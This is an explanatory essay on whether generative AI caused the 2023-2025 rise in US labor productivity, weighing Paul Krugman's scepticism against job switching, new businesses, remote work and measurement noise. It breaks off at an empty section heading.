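# Paul Krugman on whether AI explains the 2023–2025 US productivity rebound

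## The productivity rebound and how it is measured

From 2023 to 2025, output per hour worked in the United States grew faster than it had in the 2010s. Generative AI, which produces text, code or images, came into wide public use in the same years, and some commentators attributed part of the faster growth to it. Paul Krugman, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2008, doubted that AI would have large economic effects so soon. If the technology was too new to have raised productivity, the usual alternative explanations are workers moving to better jobs, new businesses and remote work.

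### What the figures measure

Labor productivity is output divided by hours worked. The headline US series, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' quarterly *Productivity and Costs* (2026), covers the nonfarm business sector, which made up about 76% of GDP in 2025. The sector excludes farms, government, nonprofit institutions and households. Hours worked include those of employees, the self-employed and unpaid family workers.

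The Bureau lists technology among the factors that can change this ratio, along with capital investment, how fully firms use their capacity, how they organize production, and the skill and effort of the people involved. For example, a builder who rents a second excavator will dig more per hour of labor without any new technology.

Economists therefore also track total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to labor and capital combined. Leaving aside changes in workers' skills, the two measures fit together like this:

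growth in output per hour ≈ growth in TFP + (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour)

Suppose output per hour rises 2%, capital per hour also rises 2%, and capital earns 40% of income. The extra capital accounts for 0.8 points of the rise, and total factor productivity (TFP) accounts for the other 1.2. Because TFP is a remainder, it includes whatever the other terms miss, though economists often treat it as a measure of technological progress. A restaurant with the same cooks and ovens serves more meals on a busy night than on a slow one, so its measured TFP rises even though its technology hasn't changed. A utilization adjustment corrects TFP for how intensively firms use their workers and machines. Economists don't observe effort directly, so they estimate the adjustment from signs such as the length of the workweek.

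Calculating labor productivity requires only data on output and hours worked. New figures come out every quarter, and most of the public argument about the rebound has relied on them.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported that productivity had risen at a 4.9% annual rate in the third quarter of 2025, while output rose at 5.4%. Hours worked therefore grew at a rate of only 0.5% (1.054 / 1.049 ≈ 1.005). These rates compound the quarter's change over four quarters. Within the quarter itself, output rose about 1.3% and hours about 0.1%, so businesses produced noticeably more with almost the same amount of labor. The 4.9% figure doesn't show why. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The 4.9% mystery*, for Fortune, that economists at Morgan Stanley thought much of the rise was cyclical and called its source "an open question".

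### From the 2010s to the end of 2025

US productivity grew slowly in the 2010s. Axios' *The two risks from the 2025 productivity boom* puts average growth in those years at 1.1%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives 1.5% for the business cycle from the end of 2007 to the end of 2019. The higher figure includes the 2008–2009 recession, when employers cut hours faster than output fell. Both figures are well below the 2.2% average since 1947.

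During the pandemic, according to the data site Convex Trade, productivity rose at a 6.4% rate in the third quarter of 2020, then fell at a 3.2% rate in the fourth quarter and a 2.4% rate in the third quarter of 2021. Much of this was due to changes in who was working. The shutdowns hit restaurants, hotels and shops hardest, and an hour of work there produces less measured output than average. Average productivity therefore rose when those hours were lost and fell as the workers came back.

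Productivity reached its low point in 2022. Haver Analytics' *U.S. Productivity Revised Slightly Higher in Q3* (2022) recorded declines at annual rates of 5.9% and 4.1% in the first two quarters, then a gain of 0.8% in the third. By then, productivity had been below its year-earlier level for three quarters in a row, for the first time since 1982. The government has since revised output for that year, so these figures show how the fall looked in late 2022 but are a less reliable guide to its exact size.

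US productivity growth picked up in the spring of 2023. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in its November 2026 release, puts growth for the whole year at 2.0%. This annual figure obscures the pickup because it compares the average for 2023 with the average for 2022, and 2023 started weakly. *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland commentary with data to late 2024, gives an average annual rate of 3.6% for the last three quarters of 2023. The November 2026 figures imply a rate nearer 4% for the same period.

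Productivity grew 3.2% in 2024, its fastest growth of the three years. The quarterly growth rates that year were 1.2%, 3.6%, 3.4% and 2.1%. In 2025 productivity grew 2.3%. It fell at a 0.1% rate in the first quarter, then grew at rates of 4.2%, 4.5% and 1.2% in the next three.

According to the annual figures, an average hour of work produced about 7.7% more in 2025 than in 2022. Three years of growth at the pre-pandemic rate of 1.5% would have raised output per hour by 4.6%. The gap to explain is therefore roughly 3%, or one percentage point a year. Compared with the 2010s rate of 1.1%, the gap is a little over 4%.

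Judging by the revised figures, productivity growth in 2023 did more than make up the ground lost in 2022. The Bureau's growth rates imply that output per hour in 2022 was roughly where steady growth of 1.5% from the end of 2019 would have put it. The fall in 2022 erased the pandemic spike and returned productivity to its old path, so there was little lost ground to recover.

### Why single quarters mislead

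A quarterly productivity figure is the difference between two large estimates, and converting it to an annual rate multiplies any error by about four. If statisticians understate output in one quarter by 0.25 percent, they understate that quarter's annualized growth by about one percentage point. If they then measure the next quarter's output correctly, they overstate its growth by about the same amount.

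Productivity was hard to measure in early 2025 because importers were rushing to get goods in ahead of new tariffs. investingLive's *US labor costs preliminary for Q2 1.6% versus 1.5% estimate* (2025) warned in August that the data "can be a little squirrely" as a result, and they did prove erratic. The early figures below come from investingLive for the first half of the year and from the Bureau's releases of early 2026 for the second half.

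| Quarter of 2025 | Early report | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1.8% | −0.9% | −0.1% |
| Second | 2.4% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Third | 4.9% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Fourth | 2.8% | 1.6% | 1.2% |

By September 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics had cut its estimate of third-quarter growth in hours worked from 0.5% to 0.2% and left output growth at 5.4%, which raised productivity growth to 5.2%. The annual update of the national accounts, which revised data back to 2021, then lowered output growth to 4.7% and productivity growth to 4.5%.

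In August 2025, official data showed that US productivity had grown 1.3% over the previous year, about its old pace. The figure for the same four quarters has since been revised to 2.4%. The data available that summer therefore supported writers who said there was no boom.

The annual figure has been revised much less than the quarterly ones. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put productivity growth for 2025 at 2.2% in March 2026, 2.1% in September and 2.3% in November. Between the early reports and November, it revised growth in three of the year's four quarters by more than 1.5 percentage points. Arguments that rely on a single unusually strong or weak quarter therefore deserve little weight.

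Data revisions can change the conclusion even over longer spans. The Cleveland commentary uses a statistical model, developed by the economists James Kahn and Robert Rich, to distinguish changes in trend from temporary noise. The model assumes that the economy is always in one of two states, with trend growth estimated at 1.3% or 3.0% a year, and estimates the probability of each from productivity, wages and consumption. With the data available in August 2024, it still placed the economy in the slow state, despite the strong numbers of 2023. A month later, the government revised the national accounts back to 2018, adding about 0.2 points a year to productivity growth since 2019 and rather more to wages and consumption. With the data available in November, the model gave a 41% probability that the economy had been in the fast state. Most of that change came from better estimates of the past,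 not from events in the economy since August. *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* notes that the model took about two years to detect the real shifts of 1997 and 2005, and that it has also signaled shifts that did not occur, mostly around recessions.

The choice of start date does as much damage as the noise. In January 2026, with the data then running to the third quarter of 2025, all of the following were correct:

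- Productivity had grown 1.9% over the past year.
- It had grown 2.0% a year since the end of 2019, and 1.3% a year since the first quarter of 2021, according to The Productivity Institute's *Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds*.
- It had grown 2.7% a year since the start of 2023, according to Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*.

The lowest of these growth rates starts in 2021, near the top of the pandemic spike, so the 2022 decline pulls it down. The highest starts in 2023, just before the surge. People can therefore deny or promote the rebound with accurate figures by choosing a different start date. Starting at the end of 2019 avoids most of this problem because the spike and the decline cancel out. On the November 2026 figures, the rate from that date is 2.2%, compared with 1.5% in the previous cycle. That is a real improvement, but no better than the American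 average since 1947.

### A higher level or faster growth

If the rebound is real, it could be either a one-time rise in productivity (a level effect), which lifts the growth rate only while it is happening, or a lasting rise in the growth rate (a growth effect).

In a hypothetical economy, productivity normally grows 1.5% a year. Firms then find an improvement worth 3% in total and take three years to put it in place. Growth runs at about 2.5% for those three years and returns to 1.5% in the fourth. An hour of work still produces 3% more than it otherwise would have, but the improvement no longer adds to growth. In a second economy, growth rises to 2.5% and stays there. Both economies start from a productivity index of 100.

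| Year | No change | Level effect | Growth effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 104.6 | 107.7 | 107.7 |
| 10 | 116.1 | 119.5 | 128.0 |

The second and third columns are identical after three years, and both match the US gap of about 3% by 2025, so only later data can distinguish between them.

This matters for the argument about AI because some of the possible causes would raise productivity only once, while others could keep raising it. Supply chains disrupted by the pandemic could recover only once. *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* also describes the gains from remote work as inherently transitory, though they may take several years to appear in full. AI enthusiasts usually expect a growth effect, from a technology that keeps improving and that people keep finding new uses for. Three years of strong productivity growth are not enough to establish that they are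 right. Nor would a later slowdown rule out a contribution from AI, since its effect could also be a one-time gain.

Another possibility is that firms were just working their existing staff and equipment harder. In that case, part of the productivity gain would reverse once they stopped, and productivity would not stay at its higher level. The utilization adjustment is meant to account for this.

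### The dates

Productivity began to accelerate in the second quarter of 2023, which started four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Axios pointed out that ChatGPT at the time "looked more like a novelty than a business tool".

CME Group (2023) reported in September that productivity in that first strong quarter rose at a 3.5% rate because output grew 1.9% while hours worked fell 1.5%. Employment did not change, but people worked shorter weeks. AI could explain this only if firms across the country had found enough uses for a four-month-old chatbot to raise production and shorten the average workweek at once, which is hard to believe.

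The claim that AI came too late to explain the rebound is much stronger for 2023 than for 2025. By the two strong quarters in the middle of 2025, ChatGPT had been out for more than two and a half years, and The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* linked the jump to heavy business investment in AI. But businesses can invest in AI without getting more output per hour from it, and a news report's use of "as" to link investment and productivity is weak evidence that one caused the other.

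## Why Krugman thought AI had come too late

Krugman doesn't seem to have made the whole case in one place. Its parts are scattered through columns, essays and interviews from 2023 to 2026, and one important part, that too few people were using AI at work, comes mostly from other economists.

### What Krugman wrote, and when

The earliest piece is Krugman's New York Times column of March 31, 2023, "A.I. May Change Everything, But Probably Not Too Quickly", which *Productivity*, by Simanaitis, quotes at length. Krugman argued from history that large effects would be slow to arrive, and called ChatGPT and its successors "probably an economic story for the 2030s". In a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Paul Krugman on AI*, he also wrote that language models in their current form shouldn't affect projections for the next year and probably shouldn't have a large effect on those for the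 next decade. The column was a forecast, published the day before the start of the quarter in which productivity began to accelerate.

Krugman was more optimistic six months later. In *Will A.I. transform the economy, and if so, how?*, published on October 3, 2023, he considered a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI would add almost 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth, or about 15% over a decade. He found it plausible and guessed that AI would "probably matter a lot". This is hard to reconcile with the March column unless the decade of gains starts late.

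Krugman left AI out when he wrote about the strong productivity figures. In *Our Economy Isn't 'Goldilocks.' It's Better*, a New York Times column of February 1, 2024, he noted that productivity had been "rising rapidly". He was making a point about inflation, that employers can pay workers more without raising prices if workers produce more per hour. He didn't say why productivity was rising.

Krugman came closest to the full argument in a live interview on September 21, 2024, which the Economic Innovation Group published the next month as *How to Slay Economic Zombies*. He said the economy had beaten its pre-pandemic forecasts mostly because of "an unexpected surge in immigration", though people who weren't paying attention might credit new technology. He thought the jury was "still completely out" on language models.

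Immigration is a good explanation for strong GDP growth, but not for strong productivity growth. New workers raise total hours as well as total output, so output per hour need not change. Krugman had made this point earlier in the interview, when he said that a larger labor force brings faster growth but "not necessarily productivity growth". He therefore explained why GDP was strong but, at least in these texts, not why productivity was.

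### Electric motors and computers

Krugman expected a delay mainly because of a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David, "The Dynamo and the Computer". Factories had long been cramped buildings several stories high, where a single steam engine drove every machine through overhead shafts. At first, owners just replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. Only later did they give each machine its own motor, which let them spread out on one floor, arrange the machines by the flow of materials and build assembly lines.

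By Krugman's account, electric motors became widely available in the 1890s, but the big productivity gains came after World War I. In *Talking With Azeem Azhar* (Krugman, 2026), the technology writer Azeem Azhar told Krugman that, according to David's work, half of American companies had to electrify before productivity rose.

Computers followed a similar course. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. According to Chicago Booth Review, productivity grew about 1.5% a year in the two decades to 1994 and nearly 3% a year from then until the mid-2000s. In a conversation with Krugman on March 20, 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist who studies information technology, attributed much of the speedup to large business software systems, which changed how companies managed their supplies and customers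 (Krugman 2025, *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?*).

Krugman drew on only two precedents, and the length of the computer lag depends on the starting date. He described it as similar to the lag for electrification, which was roughly 25 years. Counting back 25 years from 1995 gives 1970, when computing meant punch cards and mainframes. Counting from the desktop computers of the early 1980s gives a lag of only about 13 years.

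Even the shorter lag, counted from ChatGPT's release, would put generative AI's productivity gains around 2035. The first strong quarter came only four months after the release. For AI to explain it, the gains would have had to arrive about 40 times as fast as they did with desktop computers.

The timing looks different if older kinds of AI are included. Daniel Rock, an economist who is optimistic about AI, thought the kind likely to be showing up in the productivity figures was the machine learning of the 2010s, which learns patterns from data, often to make predictions or classify things. He thought generative AI was still too new to show up in economy-wide statistics. His business partner, Andrew McAfee, paraphrased these views in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* in early 2026.

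Rock thus agrees with Krugman about ChatGPT but still gives AI some of the credit. The dates fit, since a 13-year lag from the early 2010s ends in the mid-2020s. But McAfee reports no evidence for the idea beyond Rock's judgment. Nor does the idea explain the jump in the spring of 2023, because a technology that had been spreading through businesses for a decade would more likely produce a gradual rise.

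### How far an impressive technology moves the totals

Krugman has also argued that the payoff may never amount to much, even after a delay. In a column of April 4, 2023, he compared growth in labor productivity and TFP over 25-year periods and found no great boom after the rise of the internet. He pointed out that most of what people buy is still physical goods or services delivered in person, and that the internet has not drastically changed those. He asked whether broadband had really made more difference than the washing machine, which about one in five American households had around 1920 and almost all had, or could use, by 1970.

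The usual objection is that official statistics miss free services such as online video. Krugman accepted this but replied that the statistics have always missed some benefits, and did not directly capture the fall in infant mortality from better sanitation or the cleaner air after 1970. Unmeasured benefits can explain a slowdown only if they have grown, and he doubted that they had.

In early 2026, Krugman extended the argument to smartphones in *No, AI Doesn't Justify Lower Interest Rates*, writing that the economic payoff from the mobile internet and other innovations after 2007 was "invisible in the data". He added that the boom that began around 1995 owed much to unglamorous uses of technology, such as inventory management at Walmart.

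The argument from electric motors weakens the smartphone example. If a major technology can take 25 years or more to raise productivity, a phone introduced in 2007 could still do so. Krugman can treat the years after 2007 as evidence that some technologies never matter much, or as part of a long wait, but he can't tell which is right from the figures alone.

His 25-year periods also obscure a boom that he measured elsewhere. In the October 2023 column he calculated that by the time the computer boom tapered off, productivity was about 12% higher than the earlier trend implied. That is about 1.1 percentage points of extra growth a year when spread over ten years, but less than half a point a year when averaged over 25.

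That 12% is four times the gap of roughly 3% that had opened up in the United States by 2025, so a technology far less important than the computer could explain the whole rebound if it had enough time. But the rebound added about one percentage point a year, nearly as much as computers added at their best, and computers reached that pace only after businesses had spent many years learning to use them. To explain the rebound, generative AI would have had to reach nearly the same pace at once.

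### How many hours of work AI could have changed

Many economists rejected the AI explanation because too few people were using AI. The Chicago Fed (2025) gave this in February as the main reason for their doubts. According to Faster, Please!'s *Two takes on America's emerging (maybe) productivity boom*, the research firm Capital Economics had taken the same view of the 2023 figures and added that productivity was not necessarily growing fastest in the sectors that used AI most.

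A rough calculation shows how much use would have been enough:

gain in output per hour ≈ share of all work hours that use AI × extra output in each of those hours

For the second term, Brynjolfsson told Krugman in March 2025 that companies were seeing productivity gains of 20%, 30% or 50% where they had used AI, such as in call centers and software development. The shares of hours in the table are assumptions.

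| Share of all work hours using AI | 20% more output | 30% more output | 50% more output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% |

In 2024, output per hour was about 2.2% higher than if it had grown 1.5% a year since 2022. If AI makes people 30% more productive while they use it, they would have had to use it for about 7% of all working hours to account for the whole difference. That is nearly three hours in a 40-hour week, averaged across all workers, including cooks, drivers and bricklayers.

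It is even harder to attribute the 2023 gains to AI. By the end of that year, productivity was already about 1.8% above the old trend. For AI to explain that, workers would have had to be using it for about 6% of all work hours by December, with almost all of that use added since the spring.

Lighter use would still have had an effect. If AI assisted 2% of hours in 2024 and raised output in them by 30%, it added 0.6%, or about a quarter of that year's gap. I consider that a minor but not negligible cause.

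The true figure was probably lower. Call centers and coding are among the uses where AI helps most, and a company that sees a 50% gain is more likely to talk about it than one that sees none. Saving time also doesn't always raise productivity, because an employee who finishes a report an hour early and spends the hour chatting produces no more per paid hour. But the formula counts all hours as equally valuable, and an hour of programming is worth more than average, so adjusting for that would raise the figure.

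Evidence from Denmark points to the low end. Pethokoukis (2025), in *Productivity paradox*, described the economic impact of chatbots so far as negligible, citing research on 25,000 Danish workers in late 2023 and early 2024. The United States may differ, but it would be surprising if the same chatbots had transformed its economy while barely affecting another rich one.

AI could also have raised output per hour without being used much if companies had prepared for it by buying a lot of new equipment and software, but they hadn't done so in 2023. Employ America, a research group, found that investment in software, technology hardware and research was slowing that year, while construction of houses and business structures picked up.

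### Brynjolfsson's replies

Brynjolfsson accepts that big technologies take time to raise productivity. He, Rock and the economist Chad Syverson developed the idea of the productivity J-curve, in which a new technology lowers measured productivity before raising it. This happens because companies must retrain their staff and redesign their work, and the statistics mostly count the hours this takes but not the value it creates. For example, if a computer maker builds a second factory, the building counts as investment, but the work of reorganizing the first factory to produce twice as much would not.

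Suppose a company has 100 workers who each make one unit an hour, and it assigns ten of them to redesign the production process. Output falls to 90 units for the same 100 hours of work, so measured productivity drops by 10%. When the ten return, the better process lets everyone make 5% more, and output rises to 105. Productivity appears to have jumped by almost 17% from its low point, although the new process raises it by only 5% from where it started.

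Krugman told Brynjolfsson that this made "a lot of sense", but he had a doubt about the long slump after 2005. If companies had spent those years reorganizing, offices ought to look different, but he thought office work had looked much the same from the Dilbert cartoons of the early 1990s until a couple of years ago. Brynjolfsson answered that much of the change was "under the hood", and that online shopping had taken 25 to 30 years to overtake traditional commerce in many areas.

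The J-curve is a good reply to anyone who concludes from weak figures that AI is useless, but it does little to explain strong figures in 2023. If businesses were just starting to reorganize around generative AI, their measured productivity should have been lower than usual, and something else must have more than offset that drop. For the J-curve to explain the rebound, companies would already have to be past the initial drop. Brynjolfsson argued in February 2026 that the gains had become visible (Fortune, 2026), but his evidence was the data for 2025.

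Another problem with using the theory to explain recent events is that almost any productivity figure is compatible with it, since weak growth fits the first part of the curve and strong growth fits the second. To test the theory, economists would need to measure the hidden investment directly.

A stronger reply, which McAfee makes, is that generative AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies did. Factory owners needed new buildings to get the full benefit of electricity, whereas office workers who want to try a chatbot already have computers and internet connections. AI's lag may therefore be shorter than the earlier ones, and Krugman's "2030s" may prove too late. But David's explanation for the delay with electricity was that factories had to be reorganized, which took longer than buying motors. Hospitals and insurers may likewise need years to change who does what, even if their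 employees can start using a chatbot in a minute. Even a lag one-third as long as the 13 years for desktop computers would not end until early 2027.

Brynjolfsson's timetable was similar. He has a bet with the economist Robert Gordon that US productivity growth will average more than 1.8% a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. In March 2025 he told Krugman that he had always seen the bet as being about the second half of the decade, and he described AI's contribution to national growth as still to come. The bet doesn't depend on what causes the growth, so he could win even if AI contributed nothing.

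### Krugman's record

Krugman has been wrong about a new technology before. In 1998 he predicted in the magazine Red Herring that the internet's growth would soon slow drastically, and that by about 2005 its economic impact would be "no greater than the fax machine's". In the April 2023 column he admitted that he had been wrong about the internet's growth, but maintained that on its economic impact "the skeptics have won the argument, hands down".

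In *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith, who admires Krugman, thinks Krugman has "a blind spot" about the value of new technologies. Smith points out that the computer boom was well under way when Krugman made his prediction. It is harder to say how much the internet contributed to that boom, since Brynjolfsson thinks business software mattered more.

Krugman conceded more in March 2025. He recalled that in the mid-1990s he had doubted people who said information technology was already producing a productivity boom, because he saw no sign of one in the data. "I was totally wrong," he told Brynjolfsson, and added that history led him to think Brynjolfsson was "probably right" this time.

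This concession weakens any confident forecast that AI will disappoint, but it has less bearing on the rebound. Krugman agreed that Brynjolfsson was probably right about the years ahead, and neither of them claimed that AI had caused the growth of 2023 and 2024. Krugman's situation had also changed. In the 1990s he mistakenly doubted that a boom existed because he couldn't find it in the figures, whereas in 2024 he could see that productivity was rising quickly and the open question was why.

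## Better job matches, new businesses and remote work

Economists who doubted that AI had caused the rebound usually pointed to three other changes: workers moved to better jobs, people started more businesses, and many employees now worked from home. Austan Goolsbee, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, discussed all three in his February 2025 speech *Remarks on Productivity Growth and Monetary Policy*. He thought each would raise the level of productivity once rather than produce lasting growth. Krugman had written about the same changes in 2022 and 2023, but he didn't use them to explain productivity.

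### Workers moving to better jobs

In 2021 and 2022 Americans quit their jobs at record rates. An accountant who moves from a firm with too few clients to one with too many gets more done in an hour. If enough people make moves like that, average productivity rises without any new technology.

Krugman described the quitting but did not connect it to productivity. He had believed in the "Great Resignation", the idea that the pandemic led people to give up work altogether. He took that back in an April 2022 column, published in the Star Tribune as *The Great Resignation, written in disappearing ink* (2022), because about the same share of people aged 25 to 54 were in the labor force as in 2019. Those who quit were leaving for "other, presumably better, jobs". He concluded that the economy was overheating and needed higher interest rates, because few potential workers were left to hire. A job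 can be better for the worker without being more productive, since a raise may come out of the employer's profits when labor is scarce.

The most direct evidence that job changes raised productivity comes from *Post-pandemic Productivity Dynamics in the United States*, by International Monetary Fund economists Dao and Platzer (2024). They compared 14 sectors from 2011 to 2023, measuring turnover by vacancies, quits and moves straight from one job to another, and allowed two years for turnover to affect productivity. Higher turnover went with faster productivity growth, both across sectors and over time. A two-year lag also fits the quitting of 2021 and 2022 and the productivity growth of 2023 and 2024. Apricitas' *America's Productivity Boom* suggests that the delay occurred because new hires took time to adapt to their higher-paying roles.

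But the same correlation would appear if turnover had pushed employers to automate. According to Faster, Please!, Capital Economics made roughly this argument, saying that companies that can't fill vacancies look for ways to manage with fewer people. In that case the gains came from equipment and reorganization, and the workers who changed jobs weren't necessarily better suited to their new ones.

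*Why Is Economic Growth So Good* points out that during the pandemic the United States supported people's incomes without trying to keep them with their employers, whereas Germany tried to preserve existing jobs. American workers then moved to better-paying positions, and productivity boomed in the United States but not in its peers. The comparison is suggestive, but an unrelated shock, the loss of cheap Russian gas in 2022, also hurt German industry.

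Better job matches could have raised national productivity by 3%, roughly the gap that had opened up by 2025, only if many more people than usual changed jobs. If everyone who changed jobs produced 20% more afterward, 15% of all workers would have had to make a move they wouldn't have made in normal times (0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03). Ordinary job changes don't count, because they already contribute to ordinary growth.

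Most of these moves would also have to be between employers in the same industry. *Quarterly Industry-Level Labor Productivity Data for the U.S.* (2025), a Chicago Fed article, found that shifts of activity between industries had played only a minor role since 2020, and Dao and Platzer traced the rebound mainly to growth within sectors. Waiters becoming office workers therefore can't explain much of the rebound, though accountants moving to better accounting firms might. Industry averages can't show whether moves of that second kind took place.

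The job-matching explanation is weakest for 2025. Goolsbee noted in February of that year that quit rates had returned to pre-pandemic levels. People who had moved to better jobs would still be producing more, but an unusual number of new moves was no longer adding to growth. The two strong quarters in the middle of 2025 came at least two and a half years after the record quitting, longer than the lag Dao and Platzer used.

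### New businesses

New firms can raise productivity by introducing better methods and by taking customers from less efficient competitors. Luke Pardue, policy director of the Aspen Economic Strategy Group, considered new firms the most likely cause of the rebound. *The Recent Rise in US Labor Productivity* (Pardue, 2024) reported that Americans filed 5.4 million applications to start a business in 2023, up from 3.4 million in 2019. This reversed a long decline in which the share of firms less than a year old fell from 14% in 1978 to 9% in 2020.

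In the same April 2022 column, Krugman noted that about 600,000 more people were self-employed than in 2019. He suspected that some were really employees whom gig companies had classified as contractors, but thought others had started businesses to improve their lives. He argued that the rise in self-employment helped explain why workers were so hard to find even though payroll employment, which leaves out the self-employed, was still below its pre-pandemic trend.

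Pardue's strongest evidence is research attributing a 3.1% loss of productivity since 1980 to the long shortage of start-ups. It supports the idea that new firms matter, but also suggests that they affect productivity slowly. The productivity gap to explain is about the same size, so new businesses would have had to reverse a loss that built up over decades in about three years.

A business application also doesn't show that a productive company exists. According to Pardue, start-ups have historically raised productivity when a small share of them began to expand. If new firms accounted for 5% of all hours worked and produced 20% more per hour than the firms they replaced, national productivity would rise by 1%, a third of the gap. But a bakery in its first year could easily produce less per hour than an established one, because its staff may be waiting for customers and its owner may still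 be learning to order flour. In 2024, Dao and Platzer thought it was too early to see any effect of the new firms on productivity.

Many of the applications are also in industries that contributed little to the rebound. In *Application Accepted*, a Richmond Fed note, O'Trakoun (2026) compared monthly applications in early 2026 with their 2010–2019 average and found that the total had roughly doubled. Retail, professional services and construction accounted for more than 40% of the increase. The information sector, which includes software publishing and data processing, accounted for about 2%. Pardue cites research that found especially rapid entry in high-tech industries, and some professional services firms are technology firms, so technology firms may account for more of the increase than these broad categories suggest.

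The boom has continued, with O'Trakoun finding that weekly applications, averaged over four weeks, rose from about 80,000 in early 2025 to nearly 130,000 that December. But the Bank of America Institute's *A new generation of business formation* (2026) reported that applications from businesses planning to pay wages had lagged well behind the total, most of all in the information sector. The institute suggested that AI might be letting founders manage without staff. If so, new businesses are partly a way for AI to affect the economy, not just a rival explanation for the productivity rebound. That can't apply to the original surge, which began in 2020. The institute also did not consider AI a proven source of broad productivity gains among small businesses.

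Goolsbee may be wrong that new firms would produce only a level effect. The number of start-ups jumped in 2020 and stayed high, so each year's new firms could bring further improvements. Even if that raised growth permanently, the effect would probably be small. A loss of 3.1% spread over four decades is less than a tenth of a percentage point a year, while the rebound added about one point a year.

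### Remote work

Krugman was enthusiastic about remote work because it reduced the time people spent traveling for work, a benefit that has almost nothing to do with measured productivity. Krugman (2023), in *How do we love remote work*, calculated that the average American adult spent more than 100 hours a year on this travel before the pandemic, and that the figure had fallen by about a quarter by 2021. Allowing for fuel, wear and tear, and stress, he thought the benefit was worth at least 1% of national income and perhaps several percent, but wrote that it would not show up in GDP.

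The time saved by not commuting doesn't show up in output per hour either, because commuting isn't counted as work. Someone who produces $400 of output in an eight-hour day has an official productivity of $50 an hour, whether she works from home or spends another hour commuting. If commuting counted as work, switching to working from home would raise her productivity from about $44 to $50 an hour. The official figure rises only if she gets more done in her eight hours, or spends some of the saved time on work that no one records.

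The column also supports Krugman's argument about delays. Home broadband spread mostly between 2000 and 2010, but businesses learned to use it for remote work only when the pandemic forced them to. Companies again took years to reorganize around a new technology, although this case also shows that a shock can end the delay suddenly.

Nicholas Bloom, a Stanford economist who studies remote work, argues that it raised measured productivity. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *America's productivity boom started before AI*, reported Bloom's view that productivity growth had surged after 2020 "exactly when WFH ramped up". Trials have found that people who work from home save commuting time and waste less time in the office. Bloom favors about three days at home for email and other routine tasks, and two in the office for collaboration and mentoring.

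The timing of remote work fits the productivity rebound less well than Bloom suggests. According to Pardue, Americans worked 7% of paid days at home in 2019 and about 28% in 2023, when the share had already settled. The large change came in 2020, but by 2022 productivity was back on its old path, though remote work was still far more common than before the pandemic. Productivity then accelerated in 2023 without another jump in remote work. Companies may have needed a few years to learn how to manage remote workers, but that would more likely have raised productivity gradually.

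The business cycle is a simpler explanation for the productivity surge of 2020. The San Francisco Fed's *Productivity During and Since the Pandemic* (2024) used data from 1995 to 2019 to estimate how productivity moves with unemployment. Applied to the pandemic, the estimate predicted both the surge and the later retreat well. Layoffs raised average productivity because they fell mainly on less experienced workers and left more equipment for each person still employed. From the middle of 2023, however, productivity grew somewhat faster than the estimate predicted, so the business cycle doesn't explain the whole rebound.

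Remote work's share of paid days rose by 21 percentage points, so people would also have to produce about 14% more per remote day to raise national productivity by 3% (0.21 × 0.14 ≈ 0.03). Experiments don't support a gain of that size across the economy. Bloom and colleagues found that randomly chosen workers at a Chinese call center did better at home, but another study found that productivity fell 4% when call-center workers at a large American company went remote during the pandemic. Pardue also cites research in which junior software engineers got less feedback when they worked remotely, a harm that may take years to appear.

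Fernald and Li (2023), in *Productivity in the World Economy During and After the Pandemic*, compared industries to see whether these effects add up to anything nationally. They estimated how much of each industry's work people could do from home, based on its workers' occupations, and calculated how much faster or slower its productivity had grown since the end of 2019 than from 2006 to 2019. They found essentially no relationship between the two.

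The industries best suited to remote work were already growing faster before the pandemic, so it was important to compare each industry with its own past. Without that adjustment, remote work looks like a much stronger explanation for productivity growth. Gordon and Sayed (2022), in *A New Interpretation of Productivity Growth Dynamics*, found that service industries suited to working from home could explain all of the positive productivity growth of 2020–2022. Dao and Platzer found that such industries made up eight of the ten fastest growing, but that the leading sectors were much the same as before the pandemic.

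But Fernald and Li's data end in the first quarter of 2023, just before the rebound began. The data show that remote work hadn't helped much by then, but they can't show whether it helped later.

In *Productivity and Remote Work*, Sabrina Wulff Pabilonia and Jill Janocha Redmond of the Bureau of Labor Statistics reached a more favorable result, finding a positive relationship between remote work and TFP. They used the actual increase in the share of people working mainly from home, which is a better measure than the share who could. But the relationship doesn't establish that remote work raised TFP. Software companies can let their staff work from home more easily than hospitals can, and demand for software also boomed in the pandemic.

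Remote work may therefore have helped somewhat, but there is no good evidence that it caused the acceleration in 2023. Goolsbee counted it as a level effect, since a company can move its staff out of the office only once. Fernald and Li mention ways it could raise or lower long-run growth. Companies can hire specialists from anywhere, but people who seldom meet may exchange fewer ideas.

### More workers

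Bloom also credits remote work with bringing more people into the workforce. Having more workers makes the economy bigger but doesn't necessarily raise output per hour. The same is true of immigration, which Krugman credited in 2024 for the economy's strength.

If five immigrants join an economy of 100 workers who each produce $50 of output an hour, and the newcomers produce the same amount, total output rises 5%, from $5,000 an hour to $5,250. Output per hour of work stays at $50. If the newcomers produce only $40 an hour at first, total output still rises, by 4%, but output per hour of work falls by about 1%.

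Cardiff Garcia, who interviewed Krugman for the Economic Innovation Group, suggested that highly skilled immigrants could raise the average. Krugman replied that even then it was difficult to get numbers large enough to change GDP per person very much. He also does not seem to have thought there was a productivity boom to explain. In the same interview, he said TFP growth had been "really pretty lousy" for the previous 16 or 17 years, though he cautioned that the numbers might be wrong.

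### Where the gains were largest

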